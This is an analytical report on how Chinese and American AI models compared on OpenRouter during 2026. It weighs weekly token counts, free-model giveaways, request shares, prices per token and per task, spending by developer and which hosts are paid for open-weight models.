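Developers also take a greater risk with an agent than with a chatbot. A bad answer in a chat wastes a few seconds, but an agent can change files and run commands, and a mistake in its tenth call can spoil the next thirty. Developers who keep giving such work to a Chinese model presumably think it is good enough. They had some reason to think so in February, when M2.5 scored 80.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, against 80.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

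SaaStr's article on AI agents adds that OpenRouter's customers had begun to ask for uptime guarantees, which they would probably not have needed for experiments.

The move to agents also appears outside OpenRouter, and in counts of output alone, which repeated input cannot inflate. A study by OpenAI and three American universities compared the output tokens of Codex and ChatGPT. Among OpenAI's own employees, Codex produced 99.8 per cent of them, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

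This is a good argument that the tokens represent serious use, but they do not measure how much work a model completes. Agents sometimes repeat a failed step many times, and a less efficient model can rank higher because it uses more tokens for the same work. If a model needed 60 calls for the bug fix instead of 40, it would use 3.28 million tokens, about twice as many, for the same result. Yang similarly warned that high use can reflect unnecessary calls, citing bargaining bots on shopping sites that talk to each other without producing any real business.

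### Users, requests and finished tasks

Uber has published a formula, reproduced by the software company Akka, in which AI spending equals users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token. The first five terms multiplied together give the token total, so a country's models can gain tokens without gaining users.

At Uber, however, more people started using agents. Between February and August 2026, weekly users of its agent tools grew sevenfold and weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold, so requests per user rose by only about a third. Akka's figures cover one company, but they show that a rise in agent traffic does not always come from the same few people.

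Two OpenRouter apps, the coding agent Kilo Code and HammerAI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, show how much the choice of measure matters. The figures for the thirty days to 24 August come from Codesota's *Kilo Code* (2026) and *The 30-day usage ledger* (2026). The last row assumes 40 requests per coding task, as in the bug fix, and one per chat message.

| Measure | Kilo Code | HammerAI | Ratio |
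|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8.08 trillion | 6.2 billion | about 1,300 to 1 |
| Requests | 98.5 million | 1.7 million | 58 to 1 |
| Tasks or messages from people | about 2.5 million | 1.7 million | 1.4 to 1 |

Qwen Code, another coding agent, used 7.6 billion tokens in 71,000 requests. It ranks above HammerAI by tokens, although HammerAI made 24 times as many requests.

Counting finished tasks would be the best way to measure useful work, but also the hardest. OpenRouter can see when a series of requests stops, but not whether the user was satisfied. In Willison's session, Codex checked screenshots of the game but missed the huge black spheres covering the raccoons' heads, and removed them only after he pointed them out.

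Nobody has published the number of requests or users for the Chinese and American models in February and March. If agents used Chinese models more than American ones, the Chinese lead would probably be smaller in requests than in tokens. But many requests to American models, especially Claude, also came from coding agents, and the short chats of DeepSeek's role-play users would make up a larger share of requests than of tokens. The Chinese lead could therefore be smaller in requests than in tokens, nonexistent or even larger.

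## Free models, new releases and whether the lead lasted

Free models account for part of the Chinese lead in March. OpenRouter ranks free variants separately, and subtracting them from the weekly totals removes the Chinese lead in one March week. American models led for about two weeks in April, but the Chinese lead returned at the end of that month and lasted into December, when the most used model was paid.

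### The weekly totals without free entries

In the week of 9 to 15 March, the free variant of StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash processed 1.34 trillion tokens. Without it, the Chinese total falls from 4.69 to 3.35 trillion, 2 per cent more than the American 3.294 trillion. According to 宋, the variant's usage grew by 79 per cent that week, so it must have processed about 0.75 trillion tokens the week before. Subtracting that from the Chinese total for 2 to 8 March leaves 3.44 trillion, less than the American 3.63 trillion.

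(The second subtraction assumes that the newspaper had counted Step 3.5 Flash in its total for that week. It almost certainly had. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 together had about 2.7 trillion, and the other Chinese entry on the following week's list was much too small to make up the rest of the 4.19 trillion.)

American companies offered free models too. Arcee AI, a small American developer, released Trinity Large Preview in January, and OpenRouter's *Arcee AI* (2026) lists its price as zero. 宋's article does not name the American models on the list for 2 to 8 March, so it is unclear whether Trinity was one of them. If it was, removing both countries' free models would put the Chinese models ahead again, because the recalculated American lead is only 0.19 trillion tokens and a model needed roughly half a trillion to make the list.

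xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had given models away in 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues left it out of a chart of programming use for that reason. One of its Grok models was first on OpenRouter in the week of 24 November 2025, as 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports.

The table shows the Chinese totals, in trillions of tokens, with and without these entries. The February rows leave out all of MiniMax M2.5 because its free use does not appear separately.

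| Week (2026) | Entries taken out | Chinese total before | Chinese total after | US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | MiniMax M2.5 | 4.12 | 3.30 | 2.94 |
| 16–22 February | MiniMax M2.5 | 5.16 | 2.71 | 2.70 |
| 2–8 March | Step 3.5 Flash (free) | 4.19 | 3.44 | 3.63 |
| 9–15 March | Step 3.5 Flash (free) | 4.69 | 3.35 | 3.29 |
| 16–22 March | Step 3.5 Flash (free) | 7.36 | at least 3.68 | 3.54 or 2.95 |
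| 30 March–5 April | two Qwen3.6 Plus entries | 12.96 | 6.72 | 3.03 |

The figure for 16 to 22 March is a minimum. Step 3.5 Flash ranked below Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro that week, so it cannot have accounted for more than half of the Chinese total. The rest of that total must have been larger than the minimum, because several other Chinese models were also on the list.

These subtractions understate how much people would have used Chinese models without free access, because they assume that everyone who used a free model would otherwise have used no Chinese model. Some would have paid for DeepSeek V3.2 or M2.5. The recalculation therefore shows that the lead in early March was fragile, but not that American models would have led if no models had been free.

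### Free MiniMax M2.5 in coding tools

The ranking's "free" label does not cover some giveaways. The maker of a coding tool can offer a model free to its users while it or the model's developer pays for the tokens, which may then appear under the ordinary paid entry. In February, for example, Kilo gave users of its coding tool a free week of M2.5. Another tool, Qoder (2026), offered the model free from 12 to 15 February, although Qoder's traffic may not have passed through OpenRouter.

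MiniMax had launched earlier models in the same way. *MiniMax M2.1 is Free in Kilo for a Limited Time*, by Darko from Kilo, announced a free M2.1 as a New Year's gift while MiniMax was phasing out the free version of M2. OpenRouter also had a free, rate-limited version of M2.5 (OpenRouter, *MiniMax M2.5*, 2026), but it is unclear when OpenRouter added it.

These offers cannot have produced the crossover, because the Chinese models led by 1.18 trillion tokens that week and M2.5 had only about 0.82 trillion. They could have made more difference the following week, when the Chinese lead was almost exactly equal to M2.5's total. But they would account for that whole lead only if every M2.5 token had been free, which the model's later figures make very unlikely.

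Kilo's offer ended around 19 February. M2.5's weekly traffic then fell from 2.45 trillion tokens to about 1.54 trillion in the week of 23 February to 1 March, before recovering to about 1.86 trillion the following week. It lost roughly a third of its peak traffic when the offers ended but still had most of the rest in March. By mid-April, M2.5 was down to 1.05 trillion, but MiniMax's newer M2.7 had another 0.96 trillion, bringing their combined traffic to about four-fifths of M2.5's February peak.

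### Hunter Alpha

Hunter Alpha, the anonymous model that National Business Daily left out of both national totals in mid-March, was also free. According to its description, it had a trillion parameters, could take in a million tokens at once and was suited to agents. In return for free use, the unnamed company running it recorded developers' prompts and the model's answers and could use them to improve its models.

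Many people guessed that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next major model, V4, which the company had recently hinted at. It emerged about a week later that Xiaomi's AI team had made it, as Elizabeth Greenberg reported for the technology news site DIGIT. The team's head, Luo Fuli, was a former DeepSeek researcher, which may have made the guess seem more plausible than it was. She called Hunter Alpha an "early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro". OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) now describes it similarly and directs visitors to the finished model.

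OpenRouter had listed the test version, Hunter Alpha, under OpenRouter's own name, and the newspaper's totals counted only the finished model as Chinese. Adding Hunter Alpha would raise the Chinese total for 9 to 15 March, but excluding free models would remove it again and leave the total at 3.35 trillion. A program that removed only entries labelled "free" would wrongly keep Hunter Alpha, which cost nothing but had no such label.

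The episode also offers some evidence of why developers try new models. People who sent work to Hunter Alpha did not know that it was Chinese. They were trying a large, free model that was supposed to be good at agent work. Some of the interest may have come from the DeepSeek rumour, but even then the attraction was a new release that might be very good.

### Qwen3.6 Plus and the April reversal

Alibaba made the largest giveaway of the spring, with both of its entries in the week of 30 March to 5 April free. OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026) lists a price of zero for Qwen3.6 Plus input and output, and OpenRouter listed the Preview, released three days earlier, on the same terms. Excluding the two entries' combined 6.24 trillion tokens roughly halves the Chinese total to 6.72 trillion, which is still 2.2 times the American figure.

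Very little of this traffic was output. According to OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free)*, the Preview processed 605 billion input tokens on one day and generated 2.84 billion output tokens, or one for every 213 input tokens, which is a smaller share than is usual even for agents. Developers normally pay for every token an agent sends, so they have a reason to keep its history short. A free model removes that reason, so free use may inflate a token count even when the amount of work stays the same.

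Two weeks later the lead was gone. In the week of 13 to 19 April, American models had 4.908 trillion tokens and Chinese models 4.441 trillion, according to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site that repeated the weekly figures. It was the first American lead in nearly two months. The percentage changes in the same report give the totals for the week in between:

| Week (2026) | Listed Chinese models | Listed US models |
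|---|---|---|
| 30 March–5 April | 12.96 | 3.03 |
| 6–12 April | about 5.83 | about 4.07 |
| 13–19 April | 4.441 | 4.908 |

The obvious explanation is that free access to Qwen ended, which fits the figures well up to a point. Coinlive names four Chinese models on the list for 13 to 19 April. Their tokens add up to exactly 4.441 trillion, and none is a Qwen model. The lowest of the four ranked seventh with 0.961 trillion, so Qwen3.6 Plus must have lost at least four-fifths of its traffic in two weeks. Models rarely lose customers that fast unless their price or supply changes.

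However, it is unclear when the free entries closed. ai-suka's *Qwen Code Free Tier Discontinued* (2026), a post on a small developer site, reports that Alibaba cut the free allowance for Qwen Code, its own coding tool, from 1,000 calls a day to 100 on 13 April and ended the free tier on 15 April. But Qwen Code is separate from OpenRouter, and the change came too late to explain the first week's fall, in which the Chinese total dropped by more than half. It may even have sent some users to OpenRouter, which the post recommends as an alternative.

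The loss of Qwen also explains only part of the reversal. Between the first and last weeks in the table, the Chinese total fell by 8.5 trillion tokens, and the two Qwen entries account for 6.24 trillion of that, or nearly three-quarters. If the other Chinese models had kept their 6.72 trillion, they would still have been well ahead of the American models. But their listed total fell by 2.3 trillion, because their usage declined or some of them left the list, while the American models gained 1.9 trillion. Some customers who had moved from other Chinese models to free Qwen probably went to American models afterwards.

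National Business Daily linked the fall in total traffic to rising prices for computing power in a headline on 20 April. Higher prices could have discouraged some use, but they alone do not explain why traffic to American models grew by a fifth in the same week.

The reversal was also narrow, with a gap of 0.47 trillion tokens between the two countries' listed models. Listed models had less than half of OpenRouter's 20.6 trillion tokens that week. American models had more of the unlisted traffic in the surrounding weeks, so their lead across the whole platform was probably larger.

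### The lead from late April to December

Chinese models' current run in the lead began in the week of 27 April to 3 May, and the week ending 22 November was its thirtieth. The American models had therefore kept their lead for at most two weeks. The table covers this run, in trillions of tokens.

| Week (2026) | Listed Chinese models | Listed US models | All models | Most used model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
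| 1–7 June | 14.19 | 3.2 | 36.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| 22–28 June | 20.39 | 4.25 | 46.7 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| 20–26 July | 33 | 2.34 | 58 | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 |
| 3–9 August | 34.25 | 9.17 | 69 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
| 7–13 September | 61.2 | 21.8 | 127 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 16–22 November | 111.16 | 19.21 | 210 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |
| 23–29 November | 165.94 | 18.27 | 252 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |
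| 30 November–6 December | 135.43 | 21.26 | 235 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |

The last row comes from 央广网's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), published by China's national radio broadcaster. It was the 32nd week of the run.

In several of these weeks, the cut-off could not have changed which country led. The listed Chinese models alone had 57 per cent of all OpenRouter tokens in the week of 20 to 26 July, and more than half in each of the last three weeks in the table. American models would have been behind in those weeks even if they had received every remaining token. In February, the listed Chinese models had about two-fifths of the tokens, so the cut-off could have affected the result.

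The size of the Chinese lead still depends on how many models are counted. For 23 to 29 November, *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (刘, 2026) gives an American total of 18.27 trillion tokens, while *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 13.94 trillion. The smaller total equals the sum of the two highest American models on 刘's list, GPT-6.1 Luna (7.39 trillion) and Claude Opus 5.5 (6.55 trillion). The larger total includes a third American model, in tenth place, with 4.33 trillion. Counting nine models instead of ten raises the Chinese lead from 9 times to almost 12.

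American models' use rose substantially even as they lost share on OpenRouter. Their listed total rose from 2.94 trillion tokens in the crossover week to 19.21 trillion in the week of 16 to 22 November, about 6.5 times as much. A week later, with nine models counted, it was only 4.7 times the crossover figure, so the size of the increase depends somewhat on the week chosen. The Chinese total grew 27-fold by 22 November, and the platform's total grew 15- to 17-fold from the third week of February.

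The Chinese total became much more dependent on one model in the autumn. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 100 trillion tokens in the last full week of November and 85.9 trillion the following week, when it made up 63 per cent of the listed Chinese total. Without it, the Chinese models would still have been ahead that week, with 49.5 trillion tokens against 21.26 trillion.

Measured by requests, however, Chinese companies no longer led by December, if they ever had. According to 央广网, four American companies received 46.9 per cent of OpenRouter's text requests that week and four Chinese companies received 43.9 per cent. DeepSeek was first with 30.6 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 21.4 per cent and Google with 17.6 per cent. Chinese models therefore had far more tokens from slightly fewer requests, as one would expect if they did more of the long agent work.

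Token use across the whole platform also grew because there were more requests and each used more tokens on average. OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests that week, about 7.4 times as many as a year earlier, while its tokens had grown about 38-fold since the first week of December 2025. The average request therefore had about 29,000 tokens, roughly five times as many as before.

### From free to paid: Tencent's Hy3

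The clearest test of what happens after a giveaway came in July, when the Chinese internet company Tencent ended free access to its Hy3 model on OpenRouter. The free version had ranked first for two weeks. Its weekly usage then fell by 85 per cent to 1.76 trillion tokens, according to 宋, which puts the previous week's usage at about 11.7 trillion, almost a third of the Chinese total. In the week of the drop, usage of the paid version rose more than tenfold to 3.94 trillion tokens, placing it third.

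The free version had been processing about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, so its total for the last week equals roughly one day of normal use. If OpenRouter removed it after a day, the paid version then averaged about 0.66 trillion a day, nearly 40 per cent as much, so most of the free traffic did not carry over immediately.

Use of the paid version kept growing, to about 4.8 trillion tokens in the following week and 8.05 trillion in the week of 3 to 9 August, more than two-thirds of the free version's peak. Nobody has published account histories, so the new tokens may not have come from the same customers. But people were willing to pay for a model they could have used free in mid-July, and paid use lasted longer than a week of testing.

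The Chinese total fell by only 8.6 per cent in the week when Tencent withdrew its free model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both grew, and StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash returned to the list. The loss of free Qwen in April had been followed by an American lead, but by July several paid Chinese models were popular enough that losing an even larger giveaway had little effect on the total.

Taking out the free entries now favoured the Chinese side. The only American model on the July list was the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, so a list of paid models would have had no American entry at all. In the top ten that OpenRouter published for the week to 6 September, Chinese models had 59.1 trillion tokens and American ones 16.5 trillion, or 3.6 times as many. Without the free versions of MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the ratio rises to 4.2. (Tencent's Hy4 preview, which was first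 that week, had no free label, though Hunter Alpha is a reminder that this does not prove it cost anything.)

By November the most used model was a paid one. 刘 reports that V4.1 Flash 1017 accounted for 5.2 per cent of customers' spending on coding through OpenRouter.

Yicai Global cites a survey by the bank UBS which found that Chinese developers were not paying to boost adoption and mostly had gross profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent. The first finding is hard to reconcile with Hy3 and MiniMax M3 being offered free. The margins may be right for paid tokens, but a company with such margins can still spend money on free trials.

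### Loyalty to one model or to a cheap class

To find out how quickly OpenRouter's customers change models, Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users by the month they started and measured how many were active in each later month. Users usually left quickly, but early users of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were loyal. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was an extreme exception, since its July 2024 group stayed while every later group left. No group stayed with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

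Aubakirova and colleagues explain the exceptions with the "Glass Slipper" effect. When a model is the first to do a particular job well enough, its users build their software around it and have little reason to switch. Users who don't find such a model keep trying new releases. The theory is plausible, but the researchers devised it to fit patterns already visible in the charts, and the study has no data on why users stayed or left.

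DeepSeek's users did not form a stable early group either, but some came back after leaving. Among people who started using DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, the share who were active rose around the third month, and a group that started with DeepSeek V3-0324 in July 2025 showed a similar rise around the second. The study calls this a "boomerang effect" and suggests that these users had tried other models and found DeepSeek better suited to their work. That may be so, but the study counted a person who returned for a single request the same as one who returned for good, and a temporary offer in an app could produce the same rise.

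The retention data end in November 2025, so they do not cover the models that produced the crossover. The 2026 rankings suggest that users kept switching models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro grew by 321 per cent after a large price cut in late May but was off the list a week later, according to 钟's *中国 AI 大模型周调用量连续六周超越美国，前四名均为国产模型* (2026). In September, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about a trillion tokens within 24 hours of its release. No Chinese model stayed in first place from the crossover to the autumn, and DeepSeek's return to the top depended on a series of new versions.

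But total token use of Chinese models kept rising as the leading models changed. Customers who left M2.5 or V4 Flash must often have moved to another Chinese model, or new customers must have replaced them. Tunguz found that token use of open-weight models as a group also settled at a new, higher level after each launch surge. Aubakirova and colleagues had already seen gains from open-weight releases last beyond the launch weeks in 2025, and took this as a sign of real production work.

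董's *72%的Token消耗却仅占27%的支出* cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that open-weight models had 72 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens by the second week of September. Chinese laboratories had about 69 per cent in the middle of that month. The paid use of Hy3 and DeepSeek suggests that much of this was regular work, although users briefly trying one new release after another could in theory produce such a high share.

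This looks more like a preference for cheap, capable models than for Chinese ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, an American model without open weights, entered the list after an 80 per cent price cut in the summer. In the week of 7 to 13 September it was the most used model on OpenRouter, with 18.2 trillion tokens, and accounted for more than four-fifths of the listed American total. Customers using cheap Chinese models could evidently switch to a cheap American one, and many probably did. Chinese models still had almost three times as many tokens that week, because seven of them were in the top ten and OpenAI had only one model on the list.

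## Token volume compared with price and spending

Chinese models processed most of OpenRouter's tokens from the spring of 2026, but most of the spending went to American models. In an outside estimate for 30 popular apps, Chinese developers' models accounted for about two-thirds of the tokens and a little over a quarter of the spending. The estimate supports a common press description by July of a market split between cheap, high-volume use and more expensive work.

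### The cost of an average request

In its March column, City News Service listed MiniMax M2.5 at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenRouter's page for Opus 4.6, *Anthropic*, lists the same Opus prices. MiniMax itself charged $1.20 for output, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library for calling models. The extra ten cents would raise the cost of a typical request by less than 2 per cent.

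The average request in the OpenRouter and a16z study had about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. A request of that size costs about $0.0022 on M2.5 ($0.0018 for input and $0.00044 for output) and $0.04 on Opus ($0.03 for input and $0.01 for output). A dollar therefore buys about 2.9 million tokens on M2.5, about 18 times the 160,000 it buys on Opus.

M2.5 processed 2.45 trillion tokens in its best week of February. At these prices, those tokens would have brought in about $0.86 million. Opus would have brought in the same amount from 0.14 trillion tokens, far too few to reach OpenRouter's top ten.

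This calculation assumes that everyone paid the list price, that both models received the average mix of input and output, and that both tokenizers split text into the same number of tokens. Some people used M2.5 free through coding tools, so $0.86 million is probably too high. The mix matters much less, because Opus costs 17 times as much as M2.5 for input and 23 times as much for output, so the ratio for any mix falls between 17 and 23.

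Caching makes requests cheaper on both models but leaves a large price difference between them, because both companies charge a tenth of the normal price for cached input. If 60 per cent of the input were cached, roughly the agents' rate in January, the average request would cost $0.0013 on M2.5 and $0.024 on Opus, and M2.5's weekly revenue would fall to about $0.49 million.

M2.5 and Opus are also near opposite ends of the market's price range. The next table adds other models. Its prices for Google's models and Claude Sonnet come from Codesota's *Which models do AI agents actually use?*, which covers the 30 days to mid-April.

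| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Average request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Google) | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.0008 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $0.30 | $1.10 | $0.0022 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Google) | $0.50 | $3.00 | $0.0042 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | $1.00 | $3.20 | $0.0073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.04 |

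One of Google's models cost about a third as much as M2.5, though it was older and weaker. By late 2026 Anthropic was selling Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50, also well below M2.5's February price.

Zhipu's official prices for GLM-5 at release were $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, but press reports incorrectly gave the output price as $2.55. OpenRouter's *Z.ai* shows that one company running GLM-5 on OpenRouter charged $0.95 for input and $2.55 for output in December, so the press figure may have come from a host other than Zhipu. At its official price, GLM-5 was about three times as expensive as M2.5. Zhipu also raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 per cent in the week of the release.

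### Price per token and price per task

A model with a low token price can still be expensive to use if it often fails. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (PitchBook, 2026) calculates the cost of a completed task as the cost of one attempt times the expected number of attempts, which is 1/p for a model that succeeds with probability p. By this formula, a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries costs three-quarters as much as one that succeeds on the first try, although PitchBook says it is not cheaper.

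OpenRouter's model pages include test results from the company Vals AI. On a software-repair test, M2.5 scored 74.2 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 78.2 per cent. On Vibe Code Bench, which requires a model to build a whole application, M2.5 scored 14.9 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 53.5 per cent. M2.5 would therefore need about 3.6 times as many attempts per success on Vibe Code Bench, but at an eighteenth of the price, each success would cost about a fifth as much. This estimate assumes that both models' attempts are equally long and that identifying failed attempts costs nothing.

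In practice, checking takes time. With caching, the 40-call bug fix described earlier would cost about $1.49 on Opus and 8 cents on M2.5. The $1.41 saved pays for less than a minute and a half of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. If each failure takes the engineer ten minutes, it costs $10, so switching to M2.5 loses money if it causes more than about one extra failure in every seven tasks. The difference between the two models was one in 25 on the repair test and nearly two in five on the application test.

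A company can therefore save money by sending routine fixes to a cheap model and still have good reason to pay 18 times as much per token for difficult projects.

### Spending by developer

Aubakirova and colleagues found that Anthropic received more than 60 per cent of spending on programming through OpenRouter for most of the period from May to November 2025. Its share first fell below 60 per cent in the week of 17 November. Google had about 15 per cent throughout, and OpenAI rose from about 2 per cent in July to about 8 per cent.

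(The study's text calls these shares of spending, but the chart's caption calls them shares of requests. If the caption is right, Anthropic's share of spending was probably even larger, because its models cost more than most.)

OpenRouter does not appear to have published a full breakdown of spending by developer for 2026. The closest substitute is Codesota's estimate, which takes the twenty most used models in each of 30 apps and multiplies their tokens by list prices. Sorting its results by country gives these totals:

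| Developers | Tokens (trillions) | Share of tokens | Estimated spending ($ million) | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.98 | 17% | 46.6 | 62% |
| Other American | 4.66 | 13% | 6.9 | 9% |
| Chinese | 23.94 | 67% | 21.2 | 28% |
| Others and unnamed | 0.98 | 3% | under 0.1 | under 1% |

Chinese developers' models processed 2.2 times as many tokens as American developers' models, but customers spent 2.5 times as much on the American models. The dollar amounts are probably too high, because Codesota doesn't account for caching. It estimates that spending through these apps was $74.6 million, which is about what all of OpenRouter's customers were spending in a month, judging by Sacra's revenue estimate for March. Yet the apps accounted for less than half of the platform's tokens.

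The shares of spending are more reliable than the amounts, since caching makes both countries' models cheaper. But Codesota applied Qwen3.6 Plus's later paid price to a period when much of its use was free. Without that model, the Chinese share of spending falls to 26 per cent.

Later figures are similar. In September, open-weight models accounted for 72 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and 27 per cent of spending, according to Goldman Sachs data reported by 董. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had 31 per cent of all tokens in the week to 22 November, but 刘 put its share of coding spending at 5.2 per cent.

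Vercel, an American software company, runs a competing service called AI Gateway and publishes data on both tokens and spending. Its *AI Gateway production index* reports that Anthropic had 61 per cent of spending on the service and 26 per cent of tokens in April. In May, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1 per cent to 17 per cent while its share of spending stayed near 1 per cent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026).

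Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that the combined spending share of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu more than doubled to 8.6 per cent in July, after staying below 4 per cent from April to June. The four companies accounted for 36 per cent of tokens in July. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 produced more than 90 per cent of the growth in spending share, at over eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Anthropic still had 65 per cent of spending. Like Codesota, Vercel uses list prices.

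Vercel attributes the split to customers paying more per token where an error would do more harm. Its own figures don't consistently support this. In July, back-office work's share of spending was about two and a half times its share of tokens, which fits that explanation. In April, it accounted for 15 per cent of tokens but only 6 per cent of spending, so either the pattern reversed within three months or one of the reports contains a mistake.

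#### How customers respond to price

Aubakirova and colleagues found almost no relationship between models' prices and their use. A 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, and they concluded that demand was "relatively price-inelastic". But they compared different models, and many of the cheapest were too weak for most jobs, so the result can't show how use changes when a good model becomes cheaper.

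The summer price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna is a better test of that. The price fell to a fifth of its old level, and token volume in the second week was 5.56 times that in the first. Spending therefore rose by only about 11 per cent, assuming the cut applied to all of the second week and none of the first.

Cheaper models may also have reduced OpenRouter's revenue per token. In the Sacra article *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund says it has fallen by about 60 per cent since March, but the article's other figures imply a much smaller fall. Growth of 29 per cent a month for four months raises revenue 2.8-fold, and tokens grew nearly threefold, so revenue per token would have fallen by less than 10 per cent.

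### Revenue of the Chinese companies

Yicai Global remarked in November that Chinese developers were having trouble earning money from their traffic, but a March report from City News Service was more encouraging. It said Moonshot earned more in the 20 days after it launched Kimi K2.5 than in all of 2025, which would make its average daily revenue in those 20 days at least 18 times the 2025 average.

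Those 20 days included the crossover week, but OpenRouter can't have been the only cause and may have been a minor one. At Codesota's April prices, Kimi K2.5's 1.5 trillion tokens in the crossover week would have cost customers about $0.7 million, and Moonshot may have shared that with other hosts. The column gives no revenue in dollars, so the comparison also depends on how little Moonshot earned in 2025.

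*China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Zhipu had revenue of $106 million in 2025. Codesota estimates that customers spent $6 million on Zhipu's models in 30 days, equivalent to $73 million a year. Even if caching and payments to other hosts reduced Zhipu's share to a third of that, it would be a substantial addition for a company of its size.

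Yicai Global was therefore right about the comparison with American companies, but Chinese companies' revenue was growing quickly from a low base. The examples of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 suggest that these companies can charge much more once their models can do harder work.

### Who is paid for an open-weight model

OpenRouter pays the company that ran the model, which may not be the company that developed it. Zhipu released GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run it commercially without paying a royalty. If a programmer in Chicago sends an average request to GLM-5 on Amazon's servers, Amazon receives about 0.7 cents, and Zhipu earns nothing unless it has a separate agreement with Amazon.

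A model's token count does not show which company is paid to run it, as the case of MiniMax's M2.5 illustrates. In the spring, eight hosts offered M2.5 on OpenRouter, including MiniMax itself and DigitalOcean, an American cloud company. By November only DigitalOcean and Venice were left, each running about half of the tokens, according to OpenRouter's *MiniMax*. Every M2.5 token in the ranking still counted as Chinese, although MiniMax no longer ran any of them on OpenRouter.

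Five companies hosted GLM-5 in December: its developer Zhipu, Amazon, StreamLake, Baidu and SiliconFlow. Two of them charged Zhipu's official price, and the busier of the two handled 51 per cent of the tokens. If Zhipu still charged that price, it handled at most 51 per cent, and other companies handled at least 49 per cent. Most of the money for those companies' share may have gone to Chinese businesses other than Zhipu.

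Sales outside OpenRouter can work the same way. Google Cloud's *GLM 5* lists the model as a service that Google runs for its customers. Airbnb likewise pays the American providers that run Chinese models for it.

A model's developer can still benefit from use that it isn't paid for. Programmers who learn to work with M2.5 on DigitalOcean may buy MiniMax's next model from MiniMax, and a popular free model can attract investors. Token counts don't measure these benefits.

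### The "digital electricity" claim

City News Service described China's sale of tokens as the export of "digital electricity". Feng Xin, a renewable energy investor in Shenzhen, explained to the column that when a developer in San Francisco calls a Chinese API, the request travels by undersea cable to a data centre in China, where computers use Chinese power to produce the answer. China thus exports the value of its electricity as a "high-margin digital service" without exporting the electricity itself.

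This description is accurate only when the computers are in China and a Chinese company is paid, as with a request to a Chinese company's servers in China. A request to M2.5 on an American host's servers in America meets neither condition. Xiaomi met only the second with MiMo-V2-Pro, because it earned the money but ran the model in Singapore and the Netherlands, using power bought there.

Nobody has published a breakdown of Chinese-model tokens by data-centre location for February or March. Some of the traffic was probably an export of the kind Feng described, since several Chinese developers sold access to their own models. But American customers often chose hosts in the United States to keep their data there, so the total for Chinese models can't all be counted as Chinese electricity exports.

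The claim that these exports are "high-margin" is also doubtful, because Gordon reported that Chinese AI companies were willing to give up profit margins to gain market share.

### Why the Chinese models were cheaper

OpenRouter's Justin Summerville said Chinese open models were 60 to 90 per cent cheaper than American ones, according to The Decoder.

The first is model design. GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 744 billion parameters in total but uses 40 billion per token, so each token needs roughly a nineteenth of the calculation that a model using all of them would need. It also uses a method from DeepSeek that reduces the work on long inputs. (The host must still keep every parameter in memory, which takes at least eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, so low prices depend on having enough customers to keep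 those chips busy.)

Sparse design makes a low price possible, but it may explain less of the price gap with American models, because Opus could be sparse too. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size or structure.

Competition between hosts is the other well-supported cause. In December GLM-5's input price on OpenRouter ranged from $0.60 to $1.00, and the cheapest host advertised a 40 per cent discount. Opus 4.6 had five hosts, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft's Azure, but all five charged $5 for input and $25 for output for standard service. Anthropic controls who may sell Opus, whereas a company that downloads GLM-5 can set any price that covers its costs. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, told Gordon that those costs are just "GPUs and energy", while Anthropic also has to fund research from its prices.

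However, competition can't explain most of M2.5's low price. MiniMax itself already charged only $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, and in November the cheaper of the two remaining hosts charged just 10 per cent less for input and 21 per cent less for output.

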